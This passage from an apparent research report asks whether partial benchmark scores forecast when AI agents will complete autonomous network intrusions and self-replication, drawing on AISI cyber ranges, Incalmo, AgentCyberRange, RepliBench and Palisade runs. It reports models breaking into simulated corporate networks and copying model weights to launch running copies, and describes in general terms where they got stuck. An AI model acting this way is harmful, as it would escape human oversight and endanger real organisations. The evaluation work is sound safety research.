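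GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks in June 2026, with an average of 11 steps and no complete runs. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, initially without its weights, and it finished one run in ten. Kimi K3 therefore came between two and seven weeks after GLM-5.2. Anthropic's models had taken about five months to go from a similar average to a first complete run.

Different companies made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so this does not show faster progress by one developer. Moonshot may have had an unreleased model better than GLM-5.2 for some time. But for a government worried about open-weight models, the next model can come from any of several developers, and the last public score describes only one of them. The government can therefore have very little warning even if each developer improves gradually.

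Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also depend on the score used. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, slightly more than Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. But the first complete run by an open-weight model came only three months after the first by a closed one. The second comparison is much less reliable because it rests on a single successful run. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, ten more attempts would all fail about a third of the time.

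UK AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, the suite of 41 flaws in Chrome. Kimi K3 never reached the highest level, while the strongest US models reached it on 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3 still took over the simulated company network once, although an evaluator relying on ExploitBench might have concluded that it couldn't carry out a whole attack. It probably succeeded because "The Last Ones" doesn't require anything as difficult as a complete exploit for a modern browser. Failure on a skill test is reassuring about a larger task only if the task requires that skill.

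### The task-length trend as an alternative warning

AISI also tracks progress without partial credit, using a suite of shorter, self-contained tasks that each test a particular skill, such as reverse engineering. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, and it timed experts on over a third of them. It then uses a model's success rates to calculate an 80% time horizon, much as METR does for software tasks.

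In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on software tasks implied a similar 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both performed well above this trend.

AISI presents the trend as a description of past results, not a prediction, but it can still be used to estimate what someone would have expected for a 20-hour task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Twenty hours is 75 times as long, or 6.2 doublings. A 30% success rate at 20 hours would take only 3.8 doublings under Ord's half-life model, which has a constant chance of failure per minute.

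| | 30% success on a 20-hour task | 80% success on a 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 8 months | spring 2028 | late 2029 |
| Doubling every 4.7 months | spring 2027 | early 2028 |
| First observed on "The Last Ones" | April 2026 | July 2026 |

Even the faster trend predicted the first complete runs about a year too late, and a model that finishes 8 runs in 10 more than a year and a half too late. These dates are rough. Sonnet 4.5 was somewhat behind the best cyber models of its time, and doubling the starting horizon would make the dates in the middle row 4.7 months earlier, though both would still be too late.

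Much of the error probably comes from the token budget. AISI measured the trend with only 2.5 million tokens per task, to keep results comparable over time, but no model finished "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million. With 50 million tokens per task, the best models had a horizon of about 14 hours instead of about 2, and the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper. A 14-hour horizon is only half a doubling short of 20 hours, so the mismatch with the range nearly disappears. However, AISI published those figures in July 2026, after models had begun to finish the range, so they explain why the forecast date was too late but don't show that anyone could have made a better forecast at the time.

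The suite also has too few difficult tasks to measure a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with only 2.5 million tokens. The horizon therefore can't show how quickly such a model's success rate would fall on longer tasks. Even the newer version of Mythos Preview failed 4 of its 10 runs on "The Last Ones".

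In the years before any model finished, the trend had one clear advantage over step counts because it gave a forecast date. The estimated doubling time was shrinking, so a cautious reader had reason to expect that date to move closer. Getting a date from step counts required a further assumption about the remaining steps. However, step counts measured progress on the actual attack, including the long plans and accumulated mistakes that short tasks leave out.

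The gap between short-task and range results was large for open-weight models. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, but on "The Last Ones" it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI considers the range results the weaker evidence because they come from far fewer tests. Still, both models seemed closer to finishing a long attack based on their short-task results than on the number of steps they completed on the range.

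## Zero Energy, a network with no planned route

AISI could count steps on "The Last Ones" because the designers had planted a chain of weaknesses for agents to follow. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no such chain, so it has no fixed list of steps to count. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed, while the previous model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

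### The network and the objective

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately administered parts, one each for corporate work, management and research. The protections include security software on the machines, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and a dedicated workstation for administrators.

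Each agent started on an attacking computer that could reach the network but had no login details for it. AISI gave the agent only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network and prove it by recovering a particular secret.

The models that succeeded had to do some research. They formed hypotheses about how the hardened services behaved, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

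### Three models on the same range

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that solved the range | none | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median tokens | – | not reported | 73.1 million |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

The times, tokens and costs come from Zorz. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9 rightly objects to coverage that compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, because building a test and passing it are different jobs.

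*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

With so few runs, the true success rates are uncertain, but the jump is too large to be luck. Eleven successes in a row rule out a success rate below about 76% with 95% confidence. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had twelve attempts, its failures rule out a rate above about 22%. Under Ord's half-life model, going from 22% to 76% would take about two and a half doublings of the time horizon, or about a year's progress at the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated in February. The two models came out less than five months apart, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and had replaced GPT-6 Astra with a newer version by mid-November.

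Some of that jump may come from the test conditions. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. OpenAI now uses the name Sol for its cheaper line of models, so GPT-6 Astra may also be larger than GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as newer.

A smaller budget could easily have hidden GPT-6 Astra's success too. If its tokens cost the same on average as GPT-6.2 Astra's, its median run used roughly 190 million, almost twice the limit AISI set on "The Last Ones". Under that older limit, most of its runs would have counted as failures. Stopping every run after 24 hours would also have produced failures at least half the time, and the large improvement would then have seemed to arrive with GPT-6.2 Astra.

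Between the two Astra models, the success rate had no room to rise, but the median cost fell by 61% and the median time by 64%. Once a model nearly always finishes, only cost and speed still show improvement here. Zero Energy is much harder than "The Last Ones", yet a typical success on it cost GPT-6.2 Astra about an eighth of the estimated $1,400 per success for Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones".

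### What an evaluator could have counted

An evaluator can still define milestones on a network with no planned route, but each must be a result that any route would produce. Examples might be getting a first set of working login details or controlling a first machine in the research part. It is hard to know which results are necessary. An agent might never need to enter the corporate part, for instance, so entering it would not always be progress.

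A short list of unavoidable results would also be a coarse measure. If only three or four events must occur in every successful run, a model can improve a great deal between two of them without its score changing. This seems especially likely on Zero Energy, where agents had to work out how hardened services behaved before they could get past them. An agent that understands an obstacle after ten hours of testing ideas has made real progress, but it controls no more of the network than when it began. A count of the machines or accounts it controls would stay flat during that work and could then quickly rise to the maximum.

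An evaluator could also write the list afterwards, using the logs from the 23 runs in which the Astra models solved the range. The list would consist of stages that all or most of those runs share, and the evaluator could then mark GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs against it. This would be inexpensive because it needs no new runs. However, the weaker model would get no credit for a promising route that only it tried. If the 23 solutions varied widely, the list would again be short and coarse.

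A human expert could instead read the failed runs and judge how close each came. This would catch a good hypothesis that the agent could not make work. But the judgement would depend on the expert, and one who already knew the solution would probably recognise near misses more easily than one making a forecast.

### The unintended starting position

AISI meant the agents to start outside the network and take over its outward-facing machines before they could reach anything inside. A configuration error in the range's router let them skip this step. Zorz explains that an agent could make its connections appear to come from inside the range, and so reach protected internal services directly from its starting computer. It still had no login details. Thesis9 reports that AISI describes this as a position of assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold.

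Strictly speaking, the Astra models have not shown end-to-end success on the task AISI designed, because the error meant they didn't have to complete its first stage. They solved a shorter task, from a foothold to control of the research systems. The runs were in effect an accidental prepared-state test of the later stages.

If all three models had the same advantage, the error alone doesn't explain why two succeeded and one failed. It could have contributed if the Astra models noticed the opening and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. That would be a real difference in ability, because finding openings that the designers overlooked is part of an attacker's job.

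The error also shows what can go wrong with a milestone list based on an intended route. Suppose an evaluator had written five milestones:

1. Take over an outward-facing machine.
2. Use that machine to reach the internal services.
3. Obtain working login details.
4. Control a machine in the research part.
5. Gain administrative control of the research part.

An agent that used the router error would skip the first two milestones and score at most three out of five, even if it achieved the goal. That would do little harm, because the evaluator would see that the run had succeeded. The score would be more misleading for a model that never finished. An agent that used the error and stopped just before the last milestone would score two. So would an agent that took over an outward-facing machine, reached the internal services and got no further, even though it would be three steps from the goal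 instead of one.

Multiplying success rates would make this worse. If an agent skipped the first milestone in all twelve runs, the Bayesian calculation that Google DeepMind used would give it a success rate of about 7% on that milestone. The estimate for the whole task could then be no higher than that, however well the agent did on the rest. Crediting agents for reaching the internal services by any means would have avoided most of this error.

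According to Thesis9, AISI will split the test in the range's next version, starting some runs outside the network and others from a foothold inside it. That will show whether getting in is now the bottleneck. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra gets in from outside half the time. Its twelve successes imply, with 95% confidence, that it succeeds from a foothold at least 78% of the time, so it should finish at least 39% of runs from outside if a foothold it gains on its own is as useful as the one it got by accident.

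### How the other conditions affect the result

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested and extra vetting for people who want broader access.

The lack of human defenders is probably the most important simplification for judging the danger to real companies. Security software ran automatically, but nobody watched for intruders or responded to them. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15 hours, which would give an alert security team a long time to notice the intrusion. The test can't show whether the model would have avoided detection or kept its access.

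The designers also had to turn off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details, because they did not work well on a virtual machine running inside another. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, but the agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up newly published flaws.

The network is small and runs entirely on the company's own machines, without cloud services, real users or leftovers of old systems. AISI acknowledges that such a setup is unusual today. It gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through, so it is hard to say whether a typical company's network would be easier or harder to attack.

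None of these conditions explains why one model always failed and the next always succeeded. The result also isn't necessarily an upper limit on ability, since Zorz reports that AISI thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve performance.

### Whether other tests gave a warning

There was some warning from outside the range. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" for cyber capability, one level below "Critical". Before releasing Astra, it announced that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. One way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. The Astra models did something fairly close to this on Zero Energy.

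Anyone who took that announcement seriously had reason to expect trouble for a range like Zero Energy, even without access to the model. But OpenAI based the announcement on tests of Astra itself, so it doesn't show that anyone could have used GPT-5.6 Sol's scores to predict the jump.

Another evaluator, Irregular, compared the two models directly. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a sharp increase in cyber capability on the company's own challenges. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in real software that GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified. Its successful runs also cost much less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token for both.

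Zero Energy has no planted weaknesses, so the ability to discover new ones matters a great deal there, and this difference is consistent with the jump in performance. But the evidence for the difference also came from testing the model that succeeded.

Completing AISI's easier ranges could serve as another kind of partial score. Forecasting a date from it would require knowing how much harder each range is than the one before. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than "The Last Ones" but, as Thesis9 notes, can't put a precise number on the difference. AISI's forecasts have also tended to be too low, and it has revised them upwards repeatedly this year.

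### A missed warning, or no score to give one

The decisive evidence would be where GPT-5.6 Sol's runs stopped. Its failures hinted at what came next if it regularly gained some control inside the network and failed at the last obstacle, but probably not if it never obtained any login details. Thesis9 reports the failures but not where the runs stopped, so the question remains open.

Constantin reports that OpenAI's models solved the range on its first use. If so, nobody had a score for GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy before a stronger model solved it. Even a perfect list of milestones would have given no lead time, because a rise in partial scores is only a warning if someone measures the weaker model first.

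Anyone who relied on this range for early warning got none. But it is better to treat Zero Energy as a case in which no partial score was available, because it doesn't show that a good one would have stayed flat. The case does show that evaluators can lose early warning when they make a test more realistic, because removing the planned route also removes the steps they would have counted. AISI could recover some of that warning by running older models on each new range before the newest ones and publishing how far they get.

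## Network attack experiments in which better tools removed a bottleneck

The published results for Zero Energy don't show what stopped the weaker model. Researchers can test for a cause by giving a model one particular kind of help and seeing whether it then finishes. If that help turns near-total failure into success, it supplied most of what the model lacked, and the model's score without help understated how close it was to success.

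Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, ran this experiment at Carnegie Mellon University with a co-author from Anthropic. They built ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, with nobody defending them. One copies the network breached at the credit agency Equifax, and another is modelled on the attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company. The goal on the Colonial Pipeline network was to gain access to machines that control physical equipment. On the other nine, it was to steal all the critical data.

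Models first worked with ordinary commands on a computer that had standard security tools. They then worked through Incalmo, a software layer that takes a high-level request, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, then chooses and runs the correct commands. The researchers tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model made five attempts per network, and the researchers counted the best one because an attacker can try again.

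| | Ordinary tools | With Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Networks where a model reached every goal | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Networks where a model reached at least one goal | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Most progress on each network | 1–30% | 48–100% |
| Progress of four models on the Equifax copy | 0.8% | over 99% |

The only success with ordinary tools came when Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied one of 25 files from one network in a single attempt.

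The last two rows are partial scores. For each network, the researchers drew an attack graph, a map of the situations an attacker can reach, such as having found a machine or taken control of it. The score is the share of those situations that the model reached.

On the Equifax copy, this partial score gave no more warning of what the models could do than the zero for full success. The 0.8% is two of the map's 246 situations, which may only mean that the models had found the two machines visible from outside. Almost everything else on the map comes after the first break-in, because one of those two machines holds the login details for all 48 databases. Only the test with help showed that these models could do the rest.

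### What the models were missing

Singer and colleagues checked every command on two of the networks to see why the models failed without Incalmo. Depending on the model and network, 28–81% of commands could not have helped with the attack. Another 9–32% were relevant but wrong, often because of incorrect settings. Of the 235 commands that were both relevant and correct, 229 only located machines.

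The researchers also removed parts of Incalmo to see which mattered. One version took away the high-level tasks but kept 19 ready-made smaller actions, such as reading a file or exploiting a particular known flaw. None of the six models reached a single goal on any network. The ready-made actions already handled writing commands correctly, so the models' failure shows that they also could not combine small actions into a larger one, such as getting from one machine to the next.

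In another version, models kept the high-level tasks but could no longer query Incalmo for information about the network or which routes were open. They still succeeded on some networks, but each model reached goals on one to five fewer networks.

The missing ability was narrow in the sense that five high-level tasks were enough to supply it. But the models needed it at nearly every step, so an evaluator looking for a single hard step would probably have found many.

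Some obstacles remained even with Incalmo. Models often stopped after reaching one goal, although they could have used Incalmo to learn that other routes were open. Full success was also unreliable. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku on the Colonial Pipeline network fully succeeded in all five attempts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in four of five on the Equifax copy. On a network called Enterprise B, where an attacker has to scan again from inside, the best models covered up to 48% of the attack graph but didn't do the second scan and reached no goals.

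Smaller models using Incalmo reached every goal on five networks, whereas larger models without it didn't reach every goal on any network. Incalmo therefore made a bigger difference than model size. This is a drawback for forecasting, because when an aid brings small and large models to a similar level, their results with it can't show which is closer to succeeding alone.

### The same networks without Incalmo

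Anthropic later tested its models on these networks with only ordinary tools. *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied all the data from the Equifax network in two of five attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed all five of its attempts on that network without Incalmo but had succeeded with it.

The logs make luck a poor explanation for the newer model's two successes against none. The counts alone could easily be luck, since two equally good models would split that way in the newer one's favour 22% of the time. According to Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up during the first search for targets. In one log, it began by investigating a suspicious program on its own computer, which was probably part of the test's control software. Sonnet 4.5 identified the vulnerable application in about two minutes, then wrote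 working code to exploit a publicly known flaw without looking it up.

Singer and colleagues first published their results in January 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so anyone who treated success with Incalmo as a warning had about eight months' notice. The two models were released a little over a year apart. Success with Incalmo was a useful warning over that period, even though the earlier model's partial score without help was close to zero.

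Success with Incalmo was a weaker predictor of success without it on the other networks. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* gives results for four networks where at least one model obtained some critical data or access, and reports that no model obtained any on five others. If these nine all come from the original ten, models with Incalmo had already reached a goal on at least eight of them. In that case, by September 2025 models had achieved even partial success without Incalmo on only about half of the networks where they had succeeded with it. For the rest, success with Incalmo was a wrong predictor over that period, though it may prove right over a longer one.

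Anthropic saw the five failures as a critical gap that significantly reduced the risk of catastrophic harm, but warned that rapid improvement could make special tools less necessary. About six months later, Claude Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" without such tools.

Anthropic stopped using Incalmo in these tests because its models had improved. This brought the test closer to measuring end-to-end success, but made it harder to tell why a model failed. If Sonnet 4.5 had completed the other five networks with Incalmo, its remaining obstacle would probably have been the one earlier models faced. If it had still failed, it would probably have lacked something else as well.

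### Two stages of an attack in AgentCyberRange

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measures two stages of an attack separately and offers three levels of help. It tested six AI systems, each a model with a scaffold, usually the one the model's developer provides. The first stage, web exploitation, uses 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. In the second, post-exploitation, the agent starts from an entry point and tries to spread through an internal network. The eight networks contain 156 internal machines in total, but only 43 are on an intended attack route. The others are decoys or supporting services.

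At the first level of help, the agent gets only a starting address. At the second, it also learns which web pages are vulnerable, or how the internal network is laid out. At the third, it learns the type of each web vulnerability, or learns of specific weaknesses in the internal network. The table gives average success rates over three attempts, in percent.

| Model | Web: address only | Web: pages | Web: pages and types | Internal: address only | Internal: layout | Internal: layout and weaknesses |
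|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 32 | 33 | 32 | 33 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 21 | 24 | 15 | 11 | 30 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12 | 22 | 20 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8 | 15 | 21 | 12 | 11 | 16 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 | 15 | 15 | 11 | 11 | 15 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 13 |

Both scores are partial, because they count individual vulnerabilities and compromised machines, not whole attacks.

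Without hints, the six systems rank in the same order by average score on the web tasks and inside the networks, except that DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 tie on the web tasks. The gaps between systems differ, however. GPT-5.5 was barely ahead of Opus 4.7 on the web tasks but did twice as well inside the networks. Someone with only the web scores would have known which of the two was stronger but badly underestimated its lead in the later stage.

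The close match in rank also depends on averaging, since the rank correlation between the two stages falls from 0.99 to 0.61 for single attempts. Opus 4.7's internal score is less certain than the others because the model refused to continue in 12 runs, which Liu and colleagues excluded. Some correlation is also expected because the two stages overlap, as an agent usually has to break into an exposed service before it can spread through a network.

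### Which hints helped

The hints suggest that different things hold agents back at each stage. Telling agents which web pages were vulnerable nearly doubled the average score across the six systems, from 10% to 19%, so finding those pages was a major obstacle. Adding the type of vulnerability raised the score only to 20%. Liu and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5 detected 35% of vulnerabilities two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six interactions away. If each extra interaction cut the detection rate by the same proportion, that proportion would be about a quarter.

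Inside the networks, knowing the layout didn't help agents on average. Telling them about specific weaknesses raised the average from 14% to 23%, and GPT-5.5 reached 46%. That gain was larger than the one from Cybench's guiding questions, but no hint helped as much as Incalmo did on the Equifax copy. An agent told about a weakness still has to choose and run the commands, which Incalmo did for the models. The two experiments used different models and networks, so comparing them can't establish which kind of help matters more.

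One failure shows a kind of judgement that the agents lacked even when they could break into machines. They took control of an internal wiki but didn't search it systematically for passwords and other useful information, so they never found the route to the next two systems. Liu and colleagues then tried PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed specifically for security testing. It failed in the same way, so a specialised scaffold doesn't necessarily remove a bottleneck. (An earlier version of PentestGPT had also failed to reach any goal on Singer and colleagues' networks.)

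These scores probably understate what the systems could do with more time. Each internal run was limited to 500 steps and two hours, and GPT-5.5's runs averaged 85 minutes. GPT-5.5 sometimes finished "The Last Ones" with AISI's much larger token budget.

### Success with help as an early warning

The main reason to doubt forecasts from tests in which a model gets help is that the help may supply the ability being tested. This is a serious problem with Incalmo, which chose a suitable exploit, ran it correctly, and could list possible routes to a target. The model mainly had to decide which machine to approach next and keep going. On the Equifax copy, where one break-in reveals the login details for every database, a simple script that tried each high-level task on each machine it found might also have done well. If so, success with Incalmo would be weak evidence of the model's own ability.

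Anthropic also acknowledges that the researchers built some of Incalmo's tools with these scenarios in mind, and that an attacker would need to add new tools to threaten real networks. Incalmo had only five exploits. A model's success with it shows what the model can do when someone has already prepared tools for the network's weaknesses.

But real attackers build tools too. Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who built a framework around Claude Code, which then carried out cyber operations without people directly involved in the tactical work. An evaluator who wants to know what a skilled group can do with a model should include the tools the group could plausibly build. For that purpose, a model's success with these tools directly measures a danger that already exists, rather than forecasting a future one.

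This reply doesn't establish when a model will succeed without help, which matters for attackers who can't build such tools. The Equifax copy shows that success with help can precede unaided success by a useful margin, but the five networks where Sonnet 4.5 made no progress show that the margin varies. Success with help should be a better predictor of unaided success when the help replaces an ability that models are already gaining quickly. Writing correct commands and recognising known flaws were such abilities in 2025, when scores on capture-the-flag tasks were rising fast. Deciding to search a captured wiki for passwords may not be, so success with an aid that did this for the agent would be weaker evidence of when unaided success will come.

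Evaluators could test this by giving successive models the same graded levels of help. AgentCyberRange already provides these levels, and its first results can serve as a baseline. GPT-5.5 compromised 46% of the internal targets when given their weaknesses and 32% when given only an address. If its successors soon reach 46% with only an address, while models that gained little from the help improve more slowly, scores with help will have predicted progress that scores without help did not.

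## Agentic task suites that report both partial and full scores

AgentCyberRange scores two stages of an attack separately, whereas RepliBench, which AISI published in April 2025, divides its tasks into 20 families. These test the skills an AI agent would need to spread to new machines without human help, as in Google DeepMind's self-proliferation tasks. They cover four areas: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that define it), setting up a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running. In one task, the agent has to pass a financial service's identity checks.

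*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. An agent that succeeds in only 6.7% of single attempts has a 50% chance of at least one success in ten, so the number of families passed is compatible with very different rates of full replication. Suppose replication required one such skill from each of the four areas. An agent with a pass@10 of exactly 50% on all four would finish about 1 run in 50,000 if it had one try at each, and 1 in 16 if it had ten tries at each and kept its progress.

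According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at setting up a copy of themselves and keeping access to the machine. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate itself, because the tasks are simplified and a real agent would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing.

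### The whole chain in one run

RepliBench doesn't combine its tasks into a single run, but Air and colleagues at Palisade Research built a related task that runs from start to finish. The agent breaks into a machine that hosts a deliberately vulnerable website, copies a model and its scaffold there, and starts the copy. The run succeeds if the copy answers requests. Four of the eight milestones concern breaking in and four concern copying. Closed models can't access their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead.

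The table shows how far three models from each of two companies got. It excludes runs in which the model refused, leaving 36 to 85 runs per model.

| Model | Released | Broke in | Copied the weights | Started the copy | Finished | Average milestones, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% | 6.7 |
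| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 96% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 91% | 26% | 1% | 0% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 94% | 81% | 33% | 33% | 6.3 |

For Anthropic's models, the milestone count rose before the finish rate jumped from 16% to 81%. By the definitions used for the other cases, this looks like a useful warning. For OpenAI's models, the count fell slightly before the next model finished a third of its runs, which looks like a missed warning by the same definitions. Both judgements are retrospective, because Air and colleagues published all six results together in May 2026.

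The step count was also a poor measure of how close each model was to finishing. If the eight steps had been equally hard, an average of 6.7 would imply that Opus 4.5 finished 73% of its runs. It finished 16%, because only 6 of the 26 copies it started completed the last step, answering a request. At that rate, it would have finished only 23% of runs even if it had passed every earlier step. Opus 4.6 passed the last step in 29 of 34 runs, which accounts for most of the jump in finished runs.

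The bottleneck had moved since Opus 4, which mostly failed at copying the weights, succeeding in 8 of the 35 runs where it had found them. Only four of Opus 4's runs reached the last step, and two of those succeeded, which was too little data to show how hard that step was. An evaluator who saw the copying rate rise to 86% in the next model might therefore have wrongly expected most of its runs to finish.

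Milestone counts from different set-ups are even harder to compare. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, averaged only 4.5 milestones but finished 33% of its runs, twice the rate of Opus 4.5. Its average was low because it often failed to break in, but it finished 16 of the 28 runs in which it did break in. Its task was also easier, because it copied its own smaller weights and handed the copying to a second agent with a fresh memory.

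Some earlier experiments skipped the break-in and gave the model access to the target. Air and colleagues cite one in which Qwen2.5-32B, a much older model, copied itself in 70% of runs. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) similarly gives agents access to a company-style computing cluster and tracks them from analysing their objective to checking that the copy solved the problem. Opus 4 had full control of its target in every run but finished only 6% of them. The set-ups differ too much to tell why the success rates differ, but a success rate on the copying stage does not transfer from one set-up to another.

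RepliBench correctly identified where the difficulty lay, since setting up a copy was also the weak point in the full chain. Its high scores in mid-2025 came roughly half a year before the release of a model that usually finished the chain. This is modest support for using component scores as a warning, because the two tests only partly overlap. Air and colleagues' agents did not have to buy computing power or steal guarded weights, and their target had one easily exploited weakness and no defences. The lead time also depends on what counts as success, since Opus 4, which came out a month after RepliBench, finished 2 of 36 runs.

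### Half of the partial score for finishing

Replication tests cover few models, so suites of harmless tasks are useful for checking whether partial and full scores are correlated. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) simulates a small software company and gives agents 175 office tasks, with language models playing the colleagues. Each task has checkpoints worth different numbers of points. In one task, the agent fills in a tax form and can earn five points for correct answers and three for asking the right finance director about two ambiguous questions.

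The partial score for a task is

partial score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent earned every point, otherwise 0)

An agent that asks the director but gets the form wrong earns three of the eight points, which gives it a partial score of 19%. Getting the form right as well would raise that score to 100%, because half of the partial score is awarded only for full success. Partial and full scores would therefore correlate even if checkpoints carried no information about finishing.

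Reversing the formula gives a model's average share of the available points, which is twice its partial score minus its finish rate. Finished tasks raise this average because each counts as 100%, so the last column below shows the share of points earned on unfinished tasks only. All twelve models used the same scaffold, though the newest two ran on a later version of it.

| Model | Tasks finished | Published partial score | Points earned, all tasks | Points earned, unfinished tasks |
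|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 39.3% | 48.3% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.3% | 36.4% | 46.5% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.0% | 34.4% | 44.8% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.4% | 19.0% | 26.6% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 8.6% | 16.7% | 24.8% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.4% | 14.1% | 20.8% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9% | 12.8% | 18.7% | 13% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5.7% | 11.8% | 17.9% | 13% |
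| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.4% | 8.0% | 12.6% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 6.5% | 11.3% | 10% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.7% | 5.7% | 9.7% | 8% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 1.1% | 4.2% | 7.3% | 6% |

The published partial score and the finish rate rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Much of that agreement is automatic because finished tasks also count toward the partial score. They supplied 30.3 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 39.3 points, or 77%.

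The correlation is still 0.95 when partial credit is counted only on unfinished tasks. Models that finish more tasks also get further on the ones they fail, even though those are presumably harder on average than the ones weaker models fail. The agreement is weakest among the top models, where the one that finished the most tasks earned slightly less partial credit on its unfinished tasks than the next two did on theirs.

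These are all old models, and the correlation is only between scores measured at the same time. A small obstacle in the test could also lower full scores. On many tasks that used the company's online office software, the agents got stuck because they failed to close a welcome window. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 13% of the tasks involving that software, compared with 34% of those involving the code-hosting site. A better browsing tool might have raised the finish rate without any change to the model.

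*AgencyBench* (2026) counts a task as passed once its partial score reaches 60%, so its pass rate is a partial score with a cut-off. This may be reasonable for judging a web page's design, but it makes no sense for a break-in, because an agent that has gone 60% of the way into a network has not taken it over.

### Points for code that never runs

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) has the opposite problem, because it reports no full-completion rate. It asks agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, which takes human experts at least several days per paper. The team worked with each paper's authors to divide the job into a tree of requirements, 8,316 in all, weighted by importance. Each requirement tests whether the agent wrote the right code, whether the code ran, or whether its results matched the paper.

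The goal is to match the results, and the other two kinds give credit for progress toward it. The table separates the three kinds for two models and for the best of three attempts by human researchers. The human figures cover only three of the papers. The second scaffold prevented the model from ending early and prompted it to take one step at a time.

| | Overall score | Code written | Code run | Results matched |
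|---|---|---|---|---|
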